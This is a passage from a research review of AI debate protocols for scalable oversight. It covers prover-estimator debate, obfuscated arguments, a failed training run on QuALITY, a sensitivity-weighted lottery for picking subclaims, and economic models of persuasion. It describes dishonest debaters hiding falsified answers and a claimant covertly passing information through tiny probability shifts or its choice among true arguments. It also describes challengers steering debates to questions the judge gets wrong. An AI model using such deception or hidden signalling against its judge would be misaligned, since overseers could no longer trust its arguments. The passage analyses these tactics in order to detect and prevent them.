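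Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is the right way to err. They distrust any conclusion that depends on a precise combination of many fuzzy human judgements, and they compare stability to the checks in scientific reviews, where researchers drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion still holds. The claimant also needs only one robust argument for each question, and training should teach it to prefer that one. In code review, a claimant who puts everything into one enormous function gives the challenger good reason to assign low probabilities. If the claimant instead supplies many tests that together make a strong case, it can still win when the challenger doubts any one of them.

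How often such arguments exist is an open question. Brown-Cohen and Irving showed in 2025 that enough independent evidence for each leaf would produce a stable argument under the old definition, but a judge may be unable to tell whether the evidence is independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a short forum note, shows that even slight correlation can undermine this result. If errors in different pieces of evidence have a correlation of 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces. The corrected definition allows for linked doubts about the subclaims, but it still assumes that true subclaims settle the main claim. That assumption may fail if, for example, most papers support a claim but those papers all use the same faulty dataset.

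### Has obfuscation become less of a problem?

Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano in 2020, admired the mathematics but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of the problem. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness. It is easy to design a protocol that rejects every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting long, delicate honest arguments while rejecting dishonest ones that look the same. She said the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original report, and pointed out that it rules out any proof in which every step has to be correct.

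She thought the problem might still be manageable. It might be rare in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a short, robust argument for what they know. The honest debaters in her experiments may also have used poor tactics, and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. But she thought counterexamples were easy to find. For example, a model that learns to translate a language without any translations to learn from may know what a sentence means but have no short argument for it.

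The other possibility is a protocol that distinguishes arguments where the debaters would know where to look for a flaw from arguments where they wouldn't. A mathematician who understands why a primality test works can quickly say whether a proposed step in the proof is right, and so would notice a false one. Nobody has that kind of insight into which interval contains a factor. Such a protocol could accept the long proof and reject the long search. Prover-estimator debate doesn't make this distinction, and judges both arguments by how much they depend on each step.

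Irving agreed and wanted more experiments with people, and datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments, because he thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. The 2025 summary had already said that the result does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes expected the paper to get a new title, since she found "avoiding obfuscation" a little misleading. The 2026 version kept the title, although its abstract says the protocol mitigates the obfuscated arguments problem.

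Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, questioned why Barnes gave the result so little weight. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments hadn't realised that only completeness was at stake, and that they should change their minds considerably. His point seems fair but incomplete. Under the 2020 rules, a liar with an obfuscated argument could usually win, and the new protocol removes that advantage in theory without making anyone write out the whole tree. But it doesn't help an honest debater whose only argument is delicate, which was the case Barnes cared about.

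Pfau also proposed a test of how often robust arguments exist. Two debaters see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and they argue about whether it uses a certain theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also valid, so checking the mathematics doesn't settle the question. The honest debater has to argue from a sense of which proof is more natural, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

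### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe the first attempt to train language models with the protocol. They used questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages of several thousand words. The claimant defended one answer. Both debaters began as copies of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge. Each leaf was checked several times and decided by majority vote.

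The challenger learned from its Brier score after every round of training. This score is the squared difference between the challenger's stated probability and the truth. Lower is better, and always saying 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25. The claimant trained with reinforcement learning after every fifth round.

Neither the claimant nor the challenger improved much. The challenger's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The claimant's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. The challenger's scores still fluctuated, and the claimant's reward hovered near zero. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the challenger gave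 probabilities near 50 per cent throughout, although it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural rather than a result of scale or their implementation. They argue that a game can reward honesty at equilibrium even if ordinary training never reaches that equilibrium. This worry is reasonable, especially because the theorem shows only that a good challenger exists. As they suggest, poor subclaims, noisy verdicts and a badly calibrated challenger could also make each other worse and leave the claimant with nothing to learn from.

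However, their experiment can't establish that the cause is structural. The limitations they list include small models, little computing power, shallow trees and no direct training in how to divide a claim. They say it remains to be seen whether larger experiments would be a better test. Testing three model sizes doesn't rule out scale as the cause, since even the largest model was small and trained for only 120 rounds, which took four days. In the main experiment, the claimant had at most 100 rounds and learned in every fifth, so it received no more than 20 updates. With so few updates and a penalty for moving away from the original model, it is not surprising that the claimant hardly moved.

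The claimant's low reward is also ambiguous. In theory, a dishonest claimant should earn almost nothing against a good challenger, and even an honest one earns little. But here the challenger was poor and the claimant still didn't profit, which suggests a real failure. Against a challenger who always says 50 per cent, a claimant who knows whether a subclaim is true can win half the stake every time. These claimants either didn't know or hadn't learned to use what they knew. They barely changed, so they can't have learned to exploit much, which is hard to reconcile with Guan and Hou's statement that the debaters converged to strategies that exploit the challenger's weaknesses.

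The training differed from the protocol in ways that matter to the theory. Guan and Hou calculated rewards directly from the judge models' labels, and they do not describe stakes that rise from round to round. They also let the challenger state independent probabilities for the subclaims. In the factoring example, this would have given the claimant an unearned third of the stake.

The experiment also didn't test obfuscation. Guan and Hou planted no hidden flaws and didn't measure whether claimants used any. They describe two baselines, a standard debate in which the challenger selects the subclaim and a single model that answers the question. They report no results for either, and no final accuracy on QuALITY. They report a comparison only with the same debates between models that didn't learn. The experiment therefore shows that small models can fail to learn this protocol in a short training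 run, but it gives no reason to prefer letting the challenger choose.

Their plan for future work would separate the possible causes. They would first make sure that the judge's labels are reliable and that the subclaims support the claim. They would then train the challenger on a fixed set of subclaims until its probabilities are good, train both debaters together, and finally test deep trees with hidden flaws. If a strong model failed that last test despite a well-calibrated challenger and sensible subclaims, the case for a structural failure would be much stronger.

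## Sensitivity-based debate: a lottery set by the structure of the argument

In prover-estimator debate, a challenger who can't find a flaw still has to state probabilities that the claimant can't fault, and the one attempt to train models to do this made little progress. In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed an easier task. The challenger uses only the way the subclaims support the main claim to calculate how often to pick each one, then draws the next subclaim at random. It doesn't need to judge which subclaims are true.

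Before the debate starts, the parties fix its depth, a rule for combining answers, and a limit on how sensitive an argument may be to errors. The claimant answers the main question, divides it into subclaims and asserts an answer to each, and loses at once if those answers don't combine to give the main one. The challenger then measures how sensitive the division is. If the sensitivity exceeds the limit, the claimant loses, even if the claim is true. Otherwise the challenger draws a subclaim, and the next round is about the claimant's answer to it. After the last round, the judge answers the leaf question, and the claimant wins if its answer matches the judge's.

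### Hiding an error and looking for it

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which is easiest to understand as a game of hide-and-seek. A dishonest claimant has to falsify enough answers to make a false claim look true, and a challenger with no other information may inspect one answer.

A sensitive block is any set of answers that, if reversed, would change the verdict on the claim. If a claim needs support from a majority of 99 papers and the claimant counts 66 in favour, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block, because reversing them would leave only 49. If the claim needs support from all 99 papers, each paper is a sensitive block by itself.

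The claimant randomly chooses which block of answers to falsify, so that the challenger can't predict it, and wants each answer to have a low chance of being false. It can get that chance down to 1/ρ for every answer, but no lower for all of them at once, where ρ is the fractional block sensitivity. A high ρ therefore means an error is easy to hide.

A linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, gives the exact value. Each sensitive block B gets a weight w(B), and the problem is to

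maximise Σ w(B), where w(B) ≥ 0 and, for every subclaim, the blocks containing it have a total weight of at most 1.

The maximum is ρ. To best hide its errors, a claimant should falsify each block with probability equal to the block's weight divided by ρ.

Every linear program has a dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts the weights on the subclaims instead of the blocks. Each subclaim i gets a weight t(i), and the problem is to

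minimise Σ t(i), where t(i) ≥ 0 and the subclaims in every sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1.

The minimum is again ρ. The challenger solves this problem and picks subclaim i with probability t(i)/ρ, so each sensitive block contains the chosen subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ.

These ideas come from query complexity, the study of how many entries of an input an algorithm has to look up. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the two problems as packing weight into the blocks and hitting every block with weight. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) traces a close relative of the measure to Aaronson, who defined it by the number of entries a randomised verifier has to look up on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that ρ also measures stability in prover-estimator debate, where it limits how well a dishonest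 challenger can hide its doubts about a true argument.

### Weights for four arguments

Suppose first that the claimant counts 66 of 99 papers in favour. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of these supporting papers, so it is enough to give each one a weight of 1/17. The total weight is then 66/17, or about 3.9, which matches the ρ of about 4 for a two-thirds majority in prover-estimator debate. The challenger picks at random among the supporting papers and ignores those that the claimant counts against the claim.

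If the claimant counts only 50 of the 99 in favour, losing any one of them overturns the majority. Each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

In a chain of q steps that must all hold, each step needs a weight of 1 for the same reason, so ρ equals q, or 99 for a 99-step chain.

The weights don't have to be equal. Suppose the 66-paper argument also depends on the subclaim that the literature search was unbiased. A biased search alone would ruin the argument, so this subclaim gets a weight of 1, while each supporting paper keeps its 1/17. ρ is now about 4.9, so the challenger picks the search about one time in five and any particular paper about one time in 83. If it picked uniformly from all 67 subclaims, it would examine the search only one time in 67.

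This is an advantage over the random check that Chen and colleagues use for robust arguments, which treats every answer alike. Li and colleagues show that an argument robust enough for that check always has a bounded ρ. For example, if changing 1 per cent of the answers can never alter the conclusion, ρ is at most about 100. In a large review, a single decisive search would make the argument fail that robustness test, but it adds only 1 to ρ.

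Real arguments often have a few decisive steps. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, predicts that most practical computations have at least one. For example, an AI system may restate a problem before gathering evidence, and if the restatement is wrong, the evidence is useless. The lottery can handle one or two such steps in a round, but five would exceed a limit of 4.

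### Why the lottery can catch a lie

Suppose the claim under debate is false and the claimant's division has passed both checks. The proof that the false claim stays in the debate has four steps.

1. At least one of the claimant's answers is wrong, because correct answers would combine to show that the claim is false.
2. Correcting all the wrong answers would reverse the verdict, so together they form a sensitive block.
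3. The challenger's weights give every sensitive block a total of at least 1. This includes the block of wrong answers, although the challenger doesn't know which block that is.
4. The weights of all the subclaims add up to no more than the limit ρ. The draw therefore lands on a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

When it does, the claimant has to defend another false answer in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. Over d rounds, the chance of following false answers all the way to a leaf is at least

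1/ρ × 1/ρ × … × 1/ρ = 1/ρ^d.

The judge's answer to that leaf contradicts the claimant's, so the claimant loses. A claimant who fails a check on the way to the leaf loses sooner.

The proof does not depend on what the claimant knows. In prover-estimator debate, a claimant who had made a number by multiplying two secret primes could benefit from knowing where the factor lay. That knowledge does not help in the lottery, because the bound already allows for the best possible hiding place.

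### How many debates it takes

With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in 64. A single debate is therefore poor evidence, since a lying claimant may win 63 times out of 64. But an honest claimant with a suitable argument wins every time if the judge makes no mistakes, so one loss in a long series is enough to reject a claim. The chance that a liar survives n debates is at most

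(63/64)^n,

which falls below 5 per cent after 191 debates and below 1 per cent after 293. Changing the argument between debates doesn't help the liar, because the bound of 1 in 64 applies to each new debate whatever happened in the earlier ones.

The judge answers 191 leaf questions in such a series. If each round has 99 subclaims, the full tree has 99³, or 970,299, leaf questions. The next table gives the corresponding figures for other arguments, assuming all three rounds have the same structure and the limit is set at the ρ shown.

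| What the claimant asserts in each round | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a lie | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 papers in favour, majority needed | about 2 | 1 in 8 | 22 |
| 66 of 99 in favour, majority needed | 4 (rounded up) | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 60 of 99 in favour, majority needed | about 5.5 | 1 in 162 | 485 |
| 50 of 99 in favour, majority needed | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
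| 99 of 99 in favour, all needed | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

Ten extra papers in favour cut the number of debates from about 374,000 to 485. Only the narrowest majorities require very many debates. When every paper is needed, the series takes more debates than the tree has leaves, so reading everything would be quicker.

Raising the limit from 4 to 10 would let honest claimants use more sensitive arguments, but dishonest claimants could use the higher limit on every question, even when the honest claimant doesn't need it. A three-round series would then need 2,995 debates instead of 191. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between admitting sensitive arguments and limiting the computation needed to check them.

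Debate reduces the claimant's work less than the judge's. An honest claimant has to know the answer to every subclaim it offers, so it needs 297 answers in a three-round debate with 99 subclaims a round. A series of 191 debates needs up to 56,727 answers, about a seventeenth of the number of leaves, though the claimant can reuse some, such as those in the first round. The judge answers about one leaf question in 5,000.

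The challenger's work depends on the rule for combining answers. For a majority vote, a short formula gives the weights. An irregular rule may have a different condition for every set of subclaims, and ten subclaims form 1,023 sets, while 99 form about 6 × 10²⁹. The general method is therefore practical only when a round has few subclaims or the rule is simple. An objection that an argument is too sensitive can be easier to establish. If the majority is 50 out of 99, the challenger can point out that each of the 50 papers could overturn the result by itself, which anyone can confirm without reading the papers.

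### Honesty whatever the opponent does

A strategy is dominant if a player has no reason to abandon it, whatever the opponent does. A claimant with a suitable argument for the truth wins every debate against any challenger by answering honestly. The honest challenger makes the same calculation against every claimant, and over a long enough series of debates it will almost certainly expose a false answer.

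In prover-estimator debate, the challenger has to be matched to a particular claimant and may have to change whenever the claimant does. The lottery doesn't have to change with the claimant, and its guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, but they haven't yet tested the protocol on language models.

The word "dominant" fits the whole series better than a single debate. A challenger who recognises a false paper would do better to pick it than to draw at random with a one-in-four chance of getting it. The protocol can safely allow challengers to pick as long as the judge is reliable, because every path through an honest argument ends at a true leaf. If the judge is unreliable, a dishonest challenger could pretend to draw at random and pick a question the judge will get wrong. A public source of random numbers would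 prevent this, since anyone who knows the combining rule and the claimant's answers can calculate the weights and check the draw.

Competing debaters may also fail to learn a winning honest strategy, even when one exists. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that most theory assumes debaters already know how the judge decides. In their model, debaters face a sequence of questions and must work out the judge's standards from its verdicts. The researchers construct problems that two opposed debaters can never learn to answer, but that two cooperating debaters learn to answer after a fixed number of mistakes.

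The lottery avoids part of this difficulty because its challenger can be an ordinary computer program when the combining rule is simple, so there may be only one model to train. That model, the claimant, still has to learn which answers are true and how to support them robustly. If each debate gives a separate reward, a lie may lose the claimant only one reward in 64. Rewarding it only when it wins all 191 debates in a series would give a much clearer signal, because a liar would earn the reward less than 5 per cent of the time. However, each reward would require 191 debates.

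### Could a better rule ask fewer questions?

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better than the lottery if the only way to find out what people would say is to ask them. This holds even for a checker that can see the whole tree, get help from an honest challenger, talk to the claimant without limit, and choose each question after receiving the previous answers.

Suppose that every division in a true argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and that the checker asks m questions. There is then some false version of the argument for which the checker's chance of accepting the claim differs from its chance with the true version by at most

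m/ρ^d.

The proof uses the hide-and-seek game again. When the claim is true, the checker can't ask every leaf question often, so there is a set of leaves that it examines with probability at most m/ρ^d but that would overturn the claim if they were false. If exactly those leaves were false, the checker would get the same answers and reach the same verdict unless it asked about one of them.

With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, a checker that accepts every true claim and catches 95 per cent of false ones needs at least 0.95 × 64 questions, which rounds up to 61. The lottery needs 191, about three times as many, and the ratio stays close to three as the tree gets deeper. Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal because this comparison applies to each argument, not only the hardest ones.

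The bound counts the challenger's questions together with the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate therefore doesn't break the bound, even though its judge has to settle only one disputed step, because the debaters must first work through the full argument. The bound also assumes that every leaf contains a different question. If all the leaves of a long chain contained the same question, a single answer would settle them all.

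One way around the bound would be to use what the challenger already knows. The lottery does not use this knowledge, even when the challenger can solve the same problems as the claimant. Li and colleagues hope that a future protocol could use it, perhaps by exploiting the limits on the claimant's computing power.

Another way would be to know more about human judgement than we can learn from people's answers. Single-claimant proofs in cryptography get much of their power from rewriting a computation as algebra. Doing the same with human judgement would require something like the source code of a person's decisions, which Li and colleagues think is implausible. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about people would be enough.

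### Proofs and other delicate arguments

A short proof can pass the sensitivity test, but the lottery saves no work even for proofs that pass. Suppose a proof has 64 steps and all of them must be correct. The claimant can divide it into four parts, each part into four sections and each section into four steps, so ρ is 4 in each of three rounds. Three such rounds cannot cover a 65th step. A 95 per cent chance of catching an error takes 191 debates, whereas a judge could read all 64 steps and be certain. A proof of about a million steps would need ten rounds and more than three million debates.

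The argument that a large composite number is prime because none of ten intervals contains a factor fails by the same arithmetic. All ten subclaims have to be true, so ρ is 10 and the claimant loses in the first round. Dividing the range into four intervals would pass the test, but after three rounds each interval would still contain far too many numbers for the judge to check.

So the lottery doesn't help an honest debater whose only argument is long and delicate, a case Barnes worried about in prover-estimator debate. The two protocols cover the same class of problems. Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that people could trust only arguments whose flaws a random search would find. Li and colleagues have in effect worked out how good that search can be if the challenger weights it properly.

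Adding evidence doesn't necessarily make an argument less delicate. Suppose a claim needs ten steps, and the claimant supports each step with the majority result of three separate checks. A liar can reverse the verdict by falsifying any two checks of the same step, so each check needs a weight of one half. The 30 checks have a total weight of 15, compared with a ρ of 10 for the ten steps alone.

AISI lists this as an open research area. Theorems in computer science show how error correction can make a fragile computation reliable, and AISI asks whether anything similar is possible for arguments in ordinary language. It also suggests that protocols might tolerate more fragile arguments if they only had to prevent deliberate errors, since accidental errors are less likely to occur where they do the most damage.

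For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for proofs that a computer can check in Lean, and keeping debate for claims that depend on human judgement. A computer check would turn a proof of any length into one reliable subclaim. They call it an optimistic hope that all important claims are either precise enough for Lean or robust enough for debate. Many claims about software seem to be neither, because a program may fail if any one of its functions is wrong, and its users have described what it should do only in ordinary language.

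### The claimant still divides the argument

The lottery, rather than either debater, chooses the next subclaim, but the claimant still decides what the subclaims are. As long as the division is valid, this power has a known limit. The best a liar can do is use an argument exactly as sensitive as the rules allow and falsify as few answers as possible, such as 17 of the 66 supporting papers. The challenger will still find a false one about a quarter of the time.

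An invalid division is more dangerous. In the misleading argument about the melting ice cube, all the subclaims were true, but they left out the ice above the water. The lottery would draw a true subclaim every time, so the claimant would win all 191 debates. Li and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the combining rule accepts a division only if correct answers to the subclaims would settle the main claim. They also require this to be easy for people to check, even if that means rejecting some valid divisions. The judge's 191 rulings on leaf questions don't include these checks.

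One could instead make the validity of the division a subclaim, similar to the meta-debate question in the OpenAI rules. The claim would depend entirely on this subclaim, so the subclaim would have a weight of 1 and raise ρ from 4 to 5. Three rounds would then take 373 debates instead of 191. That number is manageable, but the claimant would also have to defend the validity of the division with a separate robust argument.

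The wording of the subclaims matters too. Suppose that all 66 supporting papers use the same faulty dataset. In Li and colleagues' example, each subclaim says that a paper is correct and supports the claim, so all 66 subclaims are false and the first draw is certain to pick a false one. If the subclaims said only that each paper supports the claim, they would all be true and no draw could pick a false one.

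Even an honest claimant often has several valid and robust arguments to choose from. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* studies how a debater can use this kind of freedom in doubly-efficient debate, where the claimant states a probability at each step. A claimant can adjust its probabilities by amounts too small to affect its chance of winning to convey information about an unrelated matter. The total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes checking for small deviations that persist over many rounds, which gives the judge more work. In the lottery, a claimant could similarly convey information through its choice among true arguments, and no draw would expose it because none of its answers would be false.

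## Economic models of a listener who can check only one fact

Well before AI debate, economists studied how a listener should decide on a speaker's request when the speaker knows all the facts and the listener can check only one. The speaker corresponds to the claimant in a debate, and the listener to the judge. These models have no tree of subclaims because the process ends after a single check, so the outcome depends almost entirely on who chooses what to check.

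### One speaker and one check

Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) describes a worker who tells an employer about two previous jobs, when the employer has time to call only one of the former bosses. Suppose the worker did either well or badly in each job, all four combinations are equally likely, and the employer wants to hire only someone who did well in both. Every worker will claim to have done well in both. An employer who calls the first boss will wrongly hire a worker who did well only in the first job, and one who calls the second boss will wrongly hire a worker who did well only in the second. Tossing a coin to decide whom to call only splits the wrong hires between these two types of worker. Rejecting everyone is unfair to the worker who did well in both jobs.

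Under any rule, the chances of misjudging these three kinds of worker add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle. The employer will therefore be wrong at least a quarter of the time, so no rule does better than rejecting everyone without a call.

The choice of rule matters more when there are three previous jobs and the employer wants someone who did well in at least two. In the table, all eight combinations are equally likely, and the employer hires if the call goes well.

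| Who chooses which boss to call | Workers the employer misjudges | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The worker | Anyone who did well in exactly one job | 37.5% |
| The employer, who always calls the first | Those who did well only in the first job, or in both of the others but not the first | 25% |
| The worker, but only from the first two | Those who did well only in the first job or only in the second | 25% |
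| A coin, from two jobs the worker names | Anyone who did well in exactly one job, half the time | 18.75% |

Glazer and Rubinstein use the L-principle to prove that no rule does better than the coin toss here, and that no deterministic rule does better than 25 per cent.

The coin helps because it makes the speaker commit to more than the listener will check. In another of their examples, a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the court can investigate only one. The court can't tell from one testimony whether the two disagree. But if the lawyer first has to state both testimonies, a random check catches a false claim of contradiction half the time. With ten equally likely testimonies for each witness, the court misjudges an average of 5 of the 100 possible pairs, compared with 9 under the best rule that doesn't use chance. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in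 the pragmatics of persuasion*, explain that without the coin the lawyer's message has no value, because the lawyer could lie about whatever the court won't check.

With two facts, the best rule errs at most a third of the time. If a request is justified with probability δ, rejecting every request errs with probability δ, and checking one of the two facts at random errs with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these two probabilities is at most 1/3.

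### When the speaker chooses

Letting the speaker choose which fact the listener checks can be the best rule, if the listener allows for the speaker choosing the more favorable one. Suppose a speaker has two scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and deserves to succeed if they add up to at least 1. The speaker will show the higher score, so a listener who accepts anything above a half will be wrong a quarter of the time. Raising the threshold to two thirds cuts the error rate to a sixth, and Glazer and Rubinstein show that no other rule does better. Tossing a coin to decide which score to check gives an error rate of a quarter.

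Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested a similar game on 192 people. A sender saw two cards numbered from 1 to 9, told a receiver what they were, and wanted the receiver to accept. The receiver was supposed to accept only if the cards added up to at least 11. In half the sessions the sender chose which card to show, and in the other half the receiver did. In theory, the receiver can do equally well whoever chooses, by accepting whenever at least one card is 7 or higher. This rule gives the wrong decision for 15 of the 81 possible hands.

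When senders chose which card to show, those who claimed a good hand showed their higher card 96 per cent of the time. When receivers chose, they checked the card with the higher claimed value only 65 per cent of the time. They therefore saw weaker cards but caught more lies: 30 per cent of their checks exposed a false claim, against less than 4 per cent when the sender chose. Receivers earned about the same under both rules, and less than they could have in theory. This is decent evidence that people can cope with a speaker who chooses the check in a simple game that they play 30 times, but it is little evidence about a judge who has never seen the kind of argument before.

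A speaker can also steer the check without the formal right to choose it. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) models a seller who recommends some of a product's features to a buyer, who may inspect any one feature before deciding whether to buy. Suppose one of three features is good. A buyer who inspects a feature at random finds the good one a third of the time. If the seller names the best two and the buyer inspects one of them, the chance rises to a half. If the seller names only the best one and the buyer inspects it, the buyer always finds the good feature. The buyer knows that the seller is steering but follows the advice anyway if the price is low enough. The fewer features the seller recommends, the lower the price has to be.

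### Letting the speaker set the odds

A speaker can influence what is checked without being able to gain from it. The main example in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) is a firm that can test a programmer in either mathematics or coding. The programmer wants the firm to believe that their total score is as high as possible. Suppose the true scores are 60 in mathematics and 30 in coding. If the firm decides in advance to test mathematics, it learns nothing about coding. If the programmer chooses the test, the firm learns that the mathematics score is 60 and that the coding score is no higher.

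Carroll and Egorov's rule reveals both scores. The programmer states what share of the total comes from mathematics, here two thirds, and the firm tests mathematics with that probability. A mathematics score of 60 then implies a total of 90, and so does a coding score of 30. If the programmer falsely says that the share is one half, a mathematics test implies a total of 120 and a coding test implies 60, which average 90. In general, for true scores x and y and a stated share p, the average total that the firm infers is

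p × (x/p) + (1 − p) × (y/(1 − p)) = x + y.

Lying therefore gains nothing on average. In another version, the programmer states both scores and the firm tests one skill, chosen with probability proportional to its claimed score. If the result doesn't match the claim, the programmer gets nothing. Exaggerating the coding score makes a coding test more likely. A programmer with a true mathematics score of 60 who does this gets an average of 60 points of credit, however large the exaggeration, instead of the 90 they would have received by being honest.

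Both versions depend on the reward rising steadily with the total. If the firm instead hires anyone with a total of at least 100, the programmer with 90 should claim a share of one half, because the firm will then see an apparent total of 120 half the time. For two skills, Carroll and Egorov prove that the listener can learn everything exactly when the reward for having both skills is never more than the sum of the rewards for having each alone. With more skills, this condition is still necessary, and it is sufficient for the reward to be submodular, meaning that improving one skill adds no more to the reward when the others are strong than when they are weak.

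One check isn't enough for the firm to learn both skill levels when the skills are only useful together. Suppose the reward equals the lower of the two scores. The firm has to test mathematics every time to deter someone who can code but knows no mathematics from claiming both skills. It also has to test coding every time to deter someone who knows mathematics but can't code, but it can test only one skill.

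A yes-or-no verdict that needs two or more true subclaims fails in the same way, because no single subclaim is enough to secure it. This applies to a verdict decided by a majority of 99 papers as well as to a proof. A single claimant facing a single check will therefore sometimes get away with a lie, whatever the odds of checking each subclaim. This is why the lottery in sensitivity-based debate has to be repeated many times.

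### Two debaters and five facts

An opponent can provide information that a single speaker would withhold. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) consider two people arguing over which of two television channels has the better weekday programmes. An expert has named the better channel for each of the five days. Both debaters know all five verdicts. The listener wants to choose the channel that won more days, but has time to hear only two verdicts. Each debater may cite only days that their own channel won, and can't lie about them. There are 32 possible sets of verdicts, and the table gives the number that lead to the wrong decision under different rules.

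| Rule | Mistakes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater wins by citing any two days | 10 |
| One debater wins by citing two days from Monday to Wednesday, or both Thursday and Friday | 4 |
| Both debaters cite one day at the same time | 5, at best |
| One debater cites a day and the other replies with one | 3, at best |

The second rule is better than the first because a channel that won three days can still satisfy it, having won either two of the first three days or both of the last two, while most pairs of days no longer count. The speaker still chooses the evidence, but from fewer options.

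Under the best rule with a reply, the second debater can validly answer Monday only with Tuesday, Tuesday with Wednesday or Friday, Wednesday with Thursday, Thursday with Tuesday or Friday, and Friday with Monday or Thursday. If the first debater cites Monday and the second replies with Wednesday, the second debater loses, even though Wednesday counts for as much as Tuesday. The second debater would have cited Tuesday if possible, so the listener can infer that Tuesday also supports the first debater. Monday doesn't answer Wednesday either, so when one debater cites Monday and the other cites Wednesday, the one who speaks first wins.

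People seem to have a similar intuition. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday or Thursday was the better reply to Tuesday, 69 per cent chose Wednesday. But an intuitive rule isn't necessarily good. In a version about five cities, the best rule for judging replies solely by whether a city is in the Far East makes seven mistakes.

The paper also mentions a rule that makes no mistakes. The first debater lists three days as support without proving anything, and the second wins only by showing that one of them went the other way. An honest first debater can list three days that support the claim, but a dishonest one has to include a day that doesn't, and the opponent will point to it. This is a one-round version of recursive debate in which the challenger chooses the subclaim. It needs proof of only one fact because the first debater is allowed to make claims that might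 be false.

### Revealing facts instead of disputing claims

The same contrast appears in a model built for AI debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes the world as a list of features, such as the pixels of an image. In each round, each debater reveals the value of one feature. The judge can check one feature, so the model assumes that debaters don't lie about feature values. They can therefore steer the judge only by choosing which features to reveal.

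If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, either debater can reveal all of them and the truth wins. With one more feature, the truth may not win. Suppose a program is safe only if it passed all five of its tests, and the judge initially gives each test a 50 per cent chance of a pass. In a four-round debate, the honest debater reveals four passes while the opponent spends every turn on irrelevant facts, and the judge still gives the program only a 50 per cent chance of being safe. If the judge had initially given each test a 1 per cent chance of a pass, the final figure would be 1 per cent. In a recursive debate, the honest debater could claim that all five tests passed, and the opponent would have to name one that failed.

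A dishonest debater can also use up the honest debater's turns. If the dishonest debater reveals that the program relies on a library with a known fault, the honest one has to use a turn to reveal that the installed version includes the fix. Kovařík and Carey show that the dishonest debater can do this repeatedly, and that some distractions take several turns to answer.

They suggest detecting such failures by running the debate again with the speaking order reversed. If the judge ends at 40 per cent with one order and 80 per cent with the other, debaters can do equally well by defending any answer in between, so some of those answers must be at least 20 points from the truth. A small difference does not rule out failure, because both orders can lead to the same wrong answer.

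Kovařík and Carey's judge updates correctly on every feature but ignores that a debater selected it. The listener in the television example learns from what the debaters leave out, so some of these failures may come from the judge's naivety. They think that broad claims which an opponent can later refute are probably critical to debate's success. With such claims, a judge who can inspect only one pixel could decide whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, once the debaters have narrowed their dispute to the colour of that pixel.

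### Facts that nobody can rearrange

All these models assume the check is accurate. Carroll and Egorov report that the version of their rule that punishes every mismatch does not work with even slight noise, because it would punish honest speakers too. In an example they constructed, a listener who lets the speaker set the odds still learns almost everything when the noise is small.

The facts are also fixed before anyone speaks, whereas a claimant in a recursive debate decides what the subclaims are. Suppose a debater's channel won only Monday and Tuesday out of five days. If the channel was better on Tuesday morning, afternoon and evening, and the debater could count these separately, it would have won four of seven periods. Every subclaim would be true, as in the misleading argument about the ice cube.

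The rule that makes no mistakes also requires an opponent who knows all five verdicts. If the second debater knows none of them and picks one of the three listed days at random, a channel that won only two days survives two times in three. The average number of mistakes then rises from zero to more than eight out of 32, about twice as many as when a single speaker has to prove two suitable days.

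## Debates steered towards questions the judge gets wrong

A selection rule decides which question reaches the judge, and its guarantee relies on the judge answering that question correctly. Li and colleagues build this requirement into their definitions by counting a question as a leaf only if people answer it correctly. The theorem therefore doesn't cover arguments that end in questions people get wrong.

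### Two per cent of the time, or nearly always

Suppose an honest claimant has a correct argument that splits each claim into ten subclaims over three rounds, giving 1,000 leaf questions, and the judge would get 20 of them wrong. If the path is random, the judge errs 2 per cent of the time. If a dishonest challenger picks the path and can tell which 20 questions the judge would get wrong, the debate will nearly always end at one of them and the challenger will win. The judge is equally good in both cases, but the 2 per cent is an average over the whole argument and does not limit the error rate when an opponent picks the question.

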